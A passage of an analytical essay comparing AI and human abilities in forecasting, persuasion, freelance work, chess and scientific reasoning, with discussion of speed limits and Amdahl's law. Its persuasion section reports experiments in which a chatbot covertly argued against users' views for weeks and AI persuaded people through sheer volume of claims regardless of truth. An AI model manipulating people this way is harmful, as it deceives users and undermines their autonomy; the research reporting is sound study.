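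That figure might overstate the AI's performance if the extra cancers were slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm. A better measure is how many women were diagnosed between screenings. Such diagnoses were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nobody knows how many of the remaining 19.5% were visible on the X-ray.

People performed well below the best possible level in chess, Go and reading mammograms, but even the best possible predictions of a teenager's life from a survey seem to be poor. In every task where people fell far short, they already had most or all of the information they needed.

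### Can AI beat trained people at forecasting?

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They were thinking particularly of teams of people, especially those with simple automated tools. They admitted that it was unclear how much to allow for minor human faults such as poor calibration. Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, events they give an 80% chance happen 80% of the time.

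The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed 284 political and economic experts for about twenty years and found that they forecast less accurately than simple formulas that extrapolated from past data. He later ran a team in a tournament for US intelligence agencies and called the most accurate 2% or so of its volunteers "superforecasters". They did much better than most people, so the ordinary expert was not near the limit of human forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about "trained" people, who are more like the superforecasters.

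ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. It uses the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports a score of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best AI model.

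Even an ideal forecaster would score above zero on uncertain events, averaging *p*(1 − *p*) for an event with a true chance *p*. That is 0.21 for the coin that lands heads 70% of the time. An ideal forecaster would score about 0.081 if every question had a true chance of 9% or 91%. But nobody knows the true chances, so 0.081 could be the best possible score or much worse than it.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters on this test. Cassi's system also ranked above them on questions from prediction markets and similar platforms. These questions often require judgement about one-off events.

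Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes weaknesses in the comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its main points are sound. The human forecasts date from 2024, and the institute has to adjust statistically because people and current systems answered different questions. The superforecasters also worked mostly alone, although teams consistently beat individuals in Tetlock's tournament.

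Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems are copying market prices. One earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum post, Dominus (2026) compared all 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested with the market prices they were given. After allowing for the number of tests, none of them, including the superforecasters, had beaten the market price. This part of the test therefore can't distinguish an excellent forecaster from one who copies the price.

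The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a better comparison, with new questions and a new human baseline each season. In spring 2026 it combined the forecasts of ten professionals and compared them with the combined forecasts of the ten best bots on 99 questions. The bots couldn't see the professionals' answers. A score of zero would mean that the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the latest figures:

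| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The last two differences are too small to be statistically significant. Individual professionals were still slightly ahead of individual bots in the summer, when they took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. The questions also covered far more than geopolitics, including Tesla's car deliveries and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares.

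Some people think AI is already ahead of humans at forecasting. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) reports meeting the founder of a forecasting company who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on a prediction market. If every bet were fair, the chance of doing this by luck would be at most about 1 in 57,000. If a million people tried, about 17 might succeed, and those are the ones who would talk about it. Far fewer than a million people run AI forecasting companies, though, so luck is not a very good explanation. But a trader can get rich by reacting to news faster or finding neglected markets, without forecasting elections any better than a superforecaster.

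Other claims of AI victories rest on questions whose answers were already known when researchers ran the test. *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on these claims because the model may have found the answers in its training data or through a web search. Live contests don't have this problem. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that on 20 August bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the summer's Metaculus Cup. A year earlier he wrote that the best models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, though he works with a company that makes one of the bots.

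The forecasting half of the prediction has therefore held up so far. No live contest on any subject has shown AI meaningfully ahead of a team of trained people. But Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for the prediction, that people are essentially at the limit, remains unproven. The bots' score rose from −20 to about zero in roughly a year. If people are at the limit, it should now level off near zero; otherwise, the bots should pull ahead over the next few seasons. Two close results in a row are too few to show which will happen.

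### Persuasion, and what the prediction was about

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure whether people change their opinions, which is easier to achieve.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated the policy again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose which policies everyone would argue about, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with a chat about something else, and how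 much further AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Points moved | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| The best 10% or so from a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at each point in their old conversations. It helped a little at most, and the small improvement could have been due to chance.

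AI's advantage came from speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 under these limits. The groups that made more claims were more persuasive, largely regardless of whether the claims were true. So the AI was more persuasive without showing any sign of better reasoning. This result is an exception to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that human slowness is irrelevant in most areas.

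When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4.

People can agree with a policy on a survey without giving anything up, so these experiments don't test the prediction. The last experiment came closer to doing so, because it asked people to give away money. They could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser whose firm used to raise money for the charity. Compared with people who had an unrelated chat, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

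Donating is a real action that costs money, and AI was more than three times as effective. But the Knight First Amendment Institute essay had already dismissed a similar test with £20 at stake, because people often give to charity voluntarily. A donor who cares about children isn't obviously acting against their own interest, and Hackenburg and colleagues themselves call the stakes low.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much a chatbot can change opinions in everyday use. They recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot they had built. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single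 conversation in which it openly tried to change their minds. The eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21.

The hidden arguments had few chances to persuade people. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned. When it did come up, the mentions typically totaled 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open attempt. People who seemed likely to see more mentions did see more, but they were no more persuaded. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since chatbots can't force people into long political arguments.

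Their study doesn't test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction either. It had no human persuaders, and it measured opinions instead of actions. It does show that the limit on chatbots' persuasion in ordinary life may be low because most people rarely talk to them about politics, which has little to do with the chatbots' skill.

The persuasion half of the prediction is therefore untested, and it will be hard to test because ethics committees are unlikely to approve experiments in persuading people to seriously harm themselves. Fraud might provide evidence, if investigators could compare how much money victims lose to AI and to human swindlers who contact similar people. However, the experiments have refuted the broader claim that trained people are already about as persuasive as anyone could be, at least for short text conversations between strangers.

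### Freelance projects

Games and survey chats are short and narrow compared with most paid work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on 240 real freelance projects, such as animating a video or drawing up an architectural plan. Each project came with its original instructions and files and the work a paid professional had delivered. Human judges decided whether a client would find the AI's version at least as good as the professional's. When the index was released in October 2025, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

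By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% at high effort, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

On nearly 59% of the projects, the best model's work was worse than what a client had bought from a professional. A model as good as the professionals would match or beat them on at least half. This is evidence that machines have not passed people in general, even though they have passed them at chess. But the share of projects on which models matched or beat the professionals rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, which is equally strong evidence against the view that ordinary work would stay out of reach because it is messy and hard to specify.

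The index can't show how far a machine might eventually surpass the professionals, because it counts a project that is far better than the professional's the same as one that only matches it. The human baseline also understates what people can do, because freelancers work to a budget and stop when the client is satisfied. With ten times the hours, many of them could have produced a better animation or plan.

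## Time and speed: what faster or longer thinking gains

More thinking can go into a project if someone spends longer on it, thinks faster, or works in parallel with others. Thinking the same thoughts faster brings the same answer sooner. The answer can improve only if the thinker uses the time saved to take more steps. For example, a chess player who looks eight moves ahead instead of four may find a better move.

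Extra thinkers help if they can divide the work, or if someone can recognise a right answer. Suppose a single attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of success. A hundred independent attempts have a 63% chance of including at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and a computer that can check proofs will identify it. If nobody can tell a right answer from a wrong one, the hundred attempts are little more useful than one.

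### Nerves, chips and copies

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with an ordinary processor, which runs ten million times faster, at two billion cycles a second. Signals travel at about 120 metres a second along the fastest nerves and at about 200 million metres a second through optical cable.

These figures greatly overstate how much faster a machine thinks. The brain makes up for its slow parts by using billions of them at once. It sends 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synaptic signals a second, which is close to the number of operations a single leading AI chip performs, though nobody knows how many operations one signal equals. A language model also needs billions of operations to produce a word. Even so, the AI in the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues wrote more than 500 times as fast as the debaters, whose time included typing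 as well as thinking.

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds that grow with computing power. A digital mind can take in and put out information faster. Current models can read several books in seconds, whereas people act on about 10 bits a second. A digital mind can also think faster, by taking steps more quickly or doing more of them at once. It can have a far larger working memory, and it can move to a better computer, possibly while still running. It can also be copied exactly, and the copies can share what they learn in bulk, even by averaging the changes that experience makes to their internal settings.

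Genewein and colleagues also mention a possible drawback, which they credit to the computer scientist Neil Lawrence. People can communicate only slowly, so they must compress what they know into general ideas. A machine without that constraint might never need to form such ideas, although training on human writing seems to give it many of ours.

### A dog's mind at high speed

Bostrom used the term "speed superintelligence" for a system that does what a human mind does, only much faster. The reading guide *Superintelligence 5* explains that he distinguished this from collective superintelligence, made of many smaller minds, and quality superintelligence, which can do mental work that people can't do in practice. In an earlier essay, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, he did not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences because, although they can do things no individual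 can, they do worse than one brain at many tasks, such as holding a conversation.

In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) used "weak superhumanity" to describe minds that surpass humans only in speed. He thought a prisoner who could think a million times faster than the jailers would surely find a way out. In two weeks of the jailers' time, the prisoner would have about 38,000 years to think. But Vinge thought "strong superhumanity" would require more than speed. He questioned whether a dog's mind running very fast would gain any human insight from "a thousand years of doggy living".

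A thousand years of thinking would surely not give a dog human insight, but dogs are a poor comparison for scientists. Dogs don't write anything down, so a dog's thousandth year would begin with little more knowledge than its tenth. People with much the same brains as ours went from stone tools to particle colliders in about 50,000 years by keeping what earlier generations had learned. A human-level mind that ran very fast and kept good notes could presumably make much of the same progress, except where it had to wait for experiments or other physical events. Vinge's objection is strongest for problems that need a concept the mind can't form at any speed. For other problems, the gain depends on how much each extra hour of thought improves the answer.

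### Fast chess and slow chess

Chess players make the same kinds of decisions under very different time limits, and computers can judge their moves. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who develops statistical tests for cheating, converts the quality of a player's moves into a rating on the Elo scale. Regan (2025), in *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds*, gives these figures, with a margin of about 25 points:

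| Format | Minutes per player for 60 moves | Quality compared with standard chess |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 150 | – |
| Rapid | 25 | −240 |
| Blitz | 5 | −575 |

A chess player with standard time could expect to score about 0.80 points a game against an equally skilled opponent with only rapid time. The benefit of each doubling of time shrinks, from about 144 rating points between blitz and rapid to about 93 between rapid and standard.

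Some people may lose much less than this. When Magnus Carlsen kept his world title in a rapid tiebreak in 2018, Regan measured his play at 2945, above his rating in standard chess, while his opponent Fabiano Caruana dropped to 2575. But Carlsen's figure is based on only three games and has a margin of error of 190 points, according to Regan's blog post *A Tiebreak Win and the Problem of Draws* (2018). Regan added in reply to a reader that an opponent's collapse can make the winner's play look better than it was.

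Time pressure also builds within a game. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026) examined 329,000 positions from online games. When players had more than half their time left, their average move was 60 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) worse than the best one. With less than 5% left, it was 136 centipawns worse.

Some of this decline occurs because players short of time also tend to be in harder positions. To separate this from the effect of haste, Dziwniel and Lu used a model trained to imitate human moves, including mistakes, based on the position and the clock. In positions from real time trouble, people blundered on 11.6% of moves and the model on 11.4%. When the researchers changed the model's clock input to show plenty of time, its blunder rate fell to 9.0%. If people would respond to extra time as the model did, haste causes only about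 a fifth of the blunders that players make in time trouble.

Chess players tend to make their worst moves when they think longest. Regan looked at players rated 2000 to 2200 in a 2024 world championship for senior teams. The moves they made within ten seconds matched a rating of 3235, far above any human champion's. The moves that took them 10 to 15 minutes matched a rating of 1235, not much better than a bright beginner's. Children under eight showed the same pattern, and Anderson and colleagues found that blunders in online games were more common on moves that took longer. Regan says his result reproduces one from *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022), which compared many decisions by the same player, so weaker players being slower can't fully explain the pattern.

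The most likely explanation is that players move at once when the right move is obvious and stop to think when they don't know what to do. Long thinking would then be a sign of a hard position, not the cause of a bad move. Regan's other figures fit this explanation. When the senior players had three minutes or less left, their quality of play fell to about 1540, compared with 2175 overall.

### Doubling an engine's search

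Chess programs make cleaner test subjects because a researcher can change how long they think without changing anything else. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a program from scratch in two and a half days, then varied how many searches it made before each move. In each search, the program follows one line of play to a new position and evaluates who is winning there.

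| Searches per move | Elo rating | Gain per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | – |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 141 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 57 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 41 |

Each rating has a margin of about 50 points, so the last two gains may not really differ, but both are well below the 141-point gain. Even with the largest budget, the program takes less than five seconds a move. With no search, it plays its initial choice of move, at the level of a good club player. With a hundred searches, it reaches master strength.

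Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, also gains less and less from extra thinking time. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) uses a simple rule that running Stockfish *s* times faster adds 143 × ln(*s*) points, or about 99 per doubling. But *Useful data*, from the Stockfish developers' wiki, reports that in games with about a minute per player, eight times as much time added 218 points, or about 73 per doubling. The gains probably shrink partly because the best engines already play almost perfectly, and more thinking can't turn a drawn position into a won one.

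The same wiki compares better thinking with faster thinking, using the chess programs Stockfish 14, released in 2021, and Stockfish 17, released in 2024. In games of about ten seconds per player, the older version needs roughly six times as long to play as well as the newer one. In one-minute games, it still lost slightly with eight times as long, and the developers estimate that it would need sixteen. Extra speed could make up for three years of better programming, but the older version needed a larger speed advantage in longer games. Braun found a similar pattern with a small program trained to copy a stronger one. The copy was 176 points behind when each made 25 searches and 258 behind when each made 250. These results support a milder version of Vinge's point, that a worse thinker can fall further behind when both get more time.

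Chess engines also gain less from thinking in parallel than from thinking for longer. Stockfish gained 218 points when it had eight times as long to think, but 179 when it had eight processor threads instead. The parallel gain is smaller because each line of search starts before the results of the others are in. In Braun's program, running sixteen searches at a time made a match about eleven times shorter. This lowered the program's strength by about 235 points with 100 searches per move, but by about 45 with 1,000, which is small enough to be chance. In a longer search, the program has time to recover from the poor choices it made while results were missing.

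### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. Researchers measure the length of this working in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Writing more working generally improves the answers, which is why companies build these models, but recent studies have found many exceptions.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks to find cases where longer reasoning makes models less accurate. In one task, models had to say how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, with irrelevant mathematics added to the question. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time with little or no reasoning, but only 85–90% of the time when it reasoned at length. DeepSeek R1 answered each question five times. When the question contained five distracting statements,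 the shortest of its answers was right about 70% of the time and the longest about 30%. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was steadier. The models' reasoning tended to reach the simple answer and then return to the distractions. Longer reasoning did not cause a similar drop in accuracy on ordinary arithmetic tests.

Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, found that models lost accuracy as they kept reasoning on standard tests of mathematics, science and programming. They stopped six models at many points in their reasoning and had them answer 16 times from each point. On average, 64.3% of the tokens came after accuracy had first reached its highest measured level, and final accuracy was 9 percentage points lower.

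Chance could produce part of this drop. If a model's true accuracy were 50% at each of 30 stopping points, with only 16 answers at each, luck would usually lift its best score to around 75%. The model would then seem to lose about 25 points by the end, although its true accuracy had not changed. This would also help explain why the drop was 17 points on hard science questions but under 2 on one of the mathematics tests, where the models were usually right and luck could not raise the peak as much.

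Another common measurement has the same flaw as judging chess players by their longest thinks. Researchers often plot accuracy among the chains of reasoning that are still running at each length. Suppose four chains are running and three have the right answer. If two of the right ones finish, accuracy among the rest falls from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, separate the two effects:

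change in accuracy = change within the chains still running + change in which chains are running

When two sizes of a DeepSeek model worked on mathematics problems, their accuracy seemed to fall between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, but the chains of reasoning that kept going were getting better. For the smaller model, a gain of 8.5 percentage points within chains was outweighed by a loss of 16.8, for a net change of −8.3. For the larger one, a gain of 20.0 points was outweighed by a loss of 24.4, for a net change of −4.4. Four other models also improved within chains.

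Models sometimes reach a right answer and then change it to a wrong one as they keep reasoning. Zhou and colleagues took 379 points at which the smaller model had the right answer and let it continue four times from each. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points, and a few problems accounted for most of the loss. Stopping every chain at its best point, which would require knowing the answers, would raise final accuracy by only about two points but would save 39% of the tokens.

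*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes research that attributes such losses to accumulating errors. If each step has a 0.1% chance of an uncorrected mistake, a chain of 1,000 steps has a 37% chance of having none. But models can correct themselves. Zhou and colleagues took chains that had the right answer and inserted a sentence claiming that the answer was wrong and giving another. Models that had to answer at once were right 32% of the time. When they could go on reasoning, they were right 94% of the time, almost as often as without the interruption.

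These experiments used small models and at most 16,384 tokens of reasoning. OpenAI's models spent 88 hours on the Navier-Stokes problem, which shows that machines can think usefully for far longer. Longer reasoning can lead to worse answers on easy questions full of distractions, but it mostly helps on hard problems with definite answers.

### People and AI agents against the clock

In 2024 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested how much people and machines gain from extra working time. Its benchmark, RE-Bench, has seven open-ended tasks in AI research engineering, such as making a program run faster on a graphics chip. Sixty-one human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. Given two hours, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as the experts. At eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead. With 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts,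 the experts scored about twice as high as the best agent.

The agents tested solutions more than ten times as fast as people, which explains their early lead. But they gained more from starting again than from continuing an attempt, so when they had more time, they used it mainly for many short attempts. People used the extra hours to understand the task and build on what they had tried.

That result is now out of date, because AI agents can keep a large project going for much longer. Genewein and colleagues mention a 2026 project in which AI translated Bun, a software tool with about 500,000 lines of code, into a different programming language in under two weeks. No human expert could do that in 32 hours. But the project was not a timed contest, so it doesn't show whether people still gain more than machines from each extra week. It also had a clear goal, and programmers could test the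 result by running it. On most of the more varied projects in the Remote Labor Index, the best model still did worse than the professional.

### Amdahl's law

Even if thinking became extremely fast, a project would still have to wait for everything else. In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl made this argument about programs of which only one part can run faster. If *p* is the share of the work that speeds up and *s* is the factor by which it does:

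total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

A year-long project might involve six months of thinking followed by six months of experiments. If the thinking goes ten times faster, it takes 0.6 months and the project takes 6.6 months, which is about 1.8 times faster overall. Even infinitely fast thinking would still leave the six months of experiments.

| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Infinitely fast thinking |
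|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If a drug takes a year to design and five years to test, faster thinking alone can make the whole project at most 1.2 times faster, because the tests still take five years. As thinking speeds up, the share of the project that can't be sped up soon matters more than further gains in thinking speed. In a one-year project that is half thinking and half experiments, going from 10 to 100 times faster thinking saves only about another 16 days.

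The law describes how long one project takes, not how many projects people finish in a year. A laboratory with a hundred copies of a good researcher could run many projects at once, if it had the equipment, but each would still take as long as its experiments did. The law also treats waiting as unproductive, but a mind 100 times faster than ours could do 50 years of thinking during six months of experiments. A hundredfold increase in thinking time adds hundreds of rating points in chess but doesn't improve predictions of a coin whose bias is already known.

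The calculation also assumes that the shares stay fixed, so that the faster thinker does the same work, including the same experiments. Research teams divide their time as they do partly because thinking is slow and expensive. If thinking became fast and cheap, they could redesign the work to spend less time waiting.

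## History and learning tests: can reasoning replace new data?

Kevin Kelly, the technology writer who objects to ranking minds on one scale, also doubts that thinking can remove much of the waiting from science. In *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog The Technium, he gave that name to the belief that a clever enough mind could solve any problem just by thinking about it. He was criticizing a story in which a superhuman AI works out protein folding in a few hours, orders proteins from laboratories, and two days later has microscopic machines that can build better machines. Kelly imagines such an AI appearing on 12 February 2045 and says "not much" would happen the next day.

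Kelly's main example is ageing. He says no mind could discover how cells age just by reading everything biologists have published, because they haven't yet collected enough of the right data. That data has to come from living cells, which take days, months or years to respond. Simulations run faster, but researchers must check them against real cells at the cells' own pace. Kelly expects a superhuman AI to speed up discovery and to ask questions no human would ask, but he denies that the discoveries would be instant.

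Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think the need for data is a much weaker constraint. They explain why in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept Amdahl's law and agree that even very fast minds must sometimes wait for results.

But they think a good reasoner can also reduce the wait for new data. It might find the answer in old observations, or find a quicker test that is just as reliable. It might run many rough tests at once, or put several questions into one complicated experiment and separate the results afterwards. It could engineer a single bacterium to make every drug on a list instead of ordering them separately. Or it could skip the test by building a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right. Only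 rereading old data and building for several guesses at once can avoid a new test, while most of the other methods still need new data and just make it quicker to collect.

Engineers think more before testing when tests are expensive. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that programmers constantly run software that doesn't quite work, while the builders of space probes try to get everything right before launch. But probe builders rely on physics that earlier experiments had settled, and they test their hardware heavily on the ground. Biologists have no theory of the cell nearly as reliable as that physics.

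Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, rejects both extremes in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He borrows the economic idea of marginal return, the gain from a little more of one input, and wants to ask how much extra intelligence would help with each task, and how soon. Particle physicists, for instance, have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. Amodei isn't sure that being superintelligent would help them much, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

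Amodei expects such limits to hold AI back severely at first and then to loosen. For example, an AI might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, or improve the system of clinical trials. He guesses that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. His company would profit from this, but the estimate also depends on whether AI can speed up or replace particular experiments, and past cases provide some evidence about that.

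### One active compound among 1,000

Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain microbe. A chemist can test any mixture of the compounds, and the test always correctly shows whether the mixture contains the active one. Testing the compounds individually could take 999 tests, because the active one might be last. If each test takes a week and the laboratory runs one at a time, the search could take 19 years.

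A better design needs ten tests. The chemist numbers the compounds from 0 to 999 and writes each number in binary, which takes ten digits. Mixture 1 contains every compound whose first digit is 1, mixture 2 contains every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. A positive test means the active compound's number has a 1 in that place, and a negative test means it has a 0, so the ten results give the full number. Since no mixture depends on the result of another, all ten tests can run in the same week.

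Nobody can guarantee finding the active compound with nine tests. Nine yes-or-no answers have only 2⁹, or 512, possible patterns, so some of the 1,000 compounds must share a pattern. If every compound is equally likely to be the active one, even an ideal reasoner with nine tests would name the right one at most 51.2% of the time. And if each test takes five years instead of a week, running all ten at once still takes five years.

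Knowledge from earlier experiments can lower the number of tests needed. A chemist who knows enough about the microbe to rule out 970 of the compounds has 30 left, and five yes-or-no tests can distinguish up to 32. Better instruments also help. Chemists now attach a different DNA tag to each compound, wash the whole mixture over a target protein, and read the tags of whatever sticks. One such experiment can search millions of compounds, because its result carries far more information than a yes or no.

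Errors increase the number of tests needed. If each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, it carries only about 0.71 bits, and finding the compound reliably takes at least about 14 tests. Real compounds can also interfere with each other in a mixture. Good design saved 989 tests here partly because testing compounds one at a time was so wasteful. A laboratory that already designs its experiments well has much less to gain.

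### Mercury, Vulcan and relativity

General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, is Yudkowsky and Soares's best case for rereading old data. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that the point where Mercury passes closest to the Sun moves round slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. The modern figure for the excess is 43 arcseconds a century, about the width of a coin seen from 100 metres. In November 1915 Einstein showed that his theory adds this much to each orbit, in radians:

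6π*GM* / (*c*² × *a* × (1 − *e*²))

Here *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* is the mass of the Sun, *c* is the speed of light, *a* is half the longest diameter of Mercury's orbit, and *e* measures how stretched the orbit is. The result is 5.02 × 10⁻⁷ radians per orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits a century, so the total is 43 arcseconds per century. Astronomers and physicists had already measured every quantity in the formula, so Einstein had nothing to adjust.

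General relativity became famous in 1919, when astronomers photographed stars near the Sun during an eclipse and found that the Sun bent their light about as much as Einstein had predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares say careful thinkers didn't need to wait for the eclipse. They argue that scientists insist on new observations because people tend to fit theories to facts they already know, and that a reasoner without this weakness could give old facts their full weight. They are right that the order of the facts makes no difference to an ideal reasoner. Einstein also corrected a serious mistake without new data. In 1911 he predicted only half the true bending of starlight, and in 1915 he doubled the figure by improving the theory.

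Le Verrier's career shows why relying on such reasoning is risky. Astronomers had known since the 1820s that Uranus was drifting off its predicted course. In 1846 he calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause this, and astronomers found Neptune on the first night they looked there. Mercury's orbit also differed from predictions, so in 1859 he made the same inference and predicted a planet inside it, which he called Vulcan. Astronomers searched for Vulcan for decades, but it doesn't exist. Nothing known at the time could have shown that the reasoning was right for Uranus and wrong for Mercury.

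When a test is expensive, it can also be cheaper to prepare for either result. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the clocks on GPS satellites, which relativity predicts will run faster in orbit than on the ground. In 1977 American engineers launched a test satellite with a correction they could switch on or off. They left it off for 20 days, found that the clock gained time at a rate within about 1% of the prediction, then switched it on. This approach works only when people can list the possible results beforehand and the extra parts are cheap.

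Duraisamy (2025) argues in *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery* that no AI could reach scientific truth by computing alone. Part of his argument uses Gödel's theorem, but the theorem concerns which truths follow from a set of axioms, not how many experiments a scientist needs. His historical example is stronger. In 1831, Michael Faraday discovered by experiment that a changing magnetic field produces an electric current, decades before James Clerk Maxwell had equations from which anyone could deduce it. But Maxwell's later work supports the case for reasoning from existing data. In the 1860s, he used Faraday's results and existing laboratory measurements to calculate that electromagnetic waves should travel at about the speed of light, and concluded that light is such a wave. Heinrich Hertz first produced the waves in a laboratory some 25 years later.

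Cases like these are a selected sample, because people remember theories that turned out right. Few people have heard of Vulcan, or of Lord Kelvin's theory that atoms are knotted vortices in an invisible fluid, which many leading physicists admired in the 1870s. Famous successes show that a brilliant reasoner can sometimes find the right theory before the data confirm it, but not how often equally attractive theories fail.

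### Genomes, proteins and gene editing

Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the Human Genome Project, begun in 1990 to read the three billion letters of human DNA. Its planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and researchers did most of the mapping in the final two years with better methods and machines. So people can work on a bottleneck once they have found it. But the gain here came from faster measurement, since researchers could not have worked out the letters by reasoning alone.

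Computing did replace some of the laboratory work. A rival company, Celera, skipped much of the slow mapping by breaking the DNA into millions of random pieces, reading them, and having computers fit the overlapping ends together. But no program could reconstruct the stretches of DNA that repeat the same sequence for longer than any piece the machines could read, because those pieces fitted together in many ways. About 8% of the genome stayed unread until 2022, when researchers finished it with machines that read much longer pieces.

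Proteins are a better example of thinking replacing measurement. Duraisamy notes that finding one protein's shape by X-ray crystallography can take months and cost thousands of dollars. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, learned to predict shapes from about 170,000 that laboratories had already measured. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, many of them accurate enough for biologists to use in place of a measurement. The AI in the story Kelly mocked began by solving this kind of problem, and AlphaFold solved much of it long before 2045. But AlphaFold needed half a century of experimental results to learn from, and the story's microscopic machines do not yet exist.

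Amodei thinks biology depends on a few discoveries of this importance, perhaps one a year, and that more talented researchers could make them ten times as often. One of his reasons is that the same people keep making them, which suggests skill, though it could also reflect the money and equipment that successful scientists attract. His other main reason is that many of the discoveries came later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a natural defence system in bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

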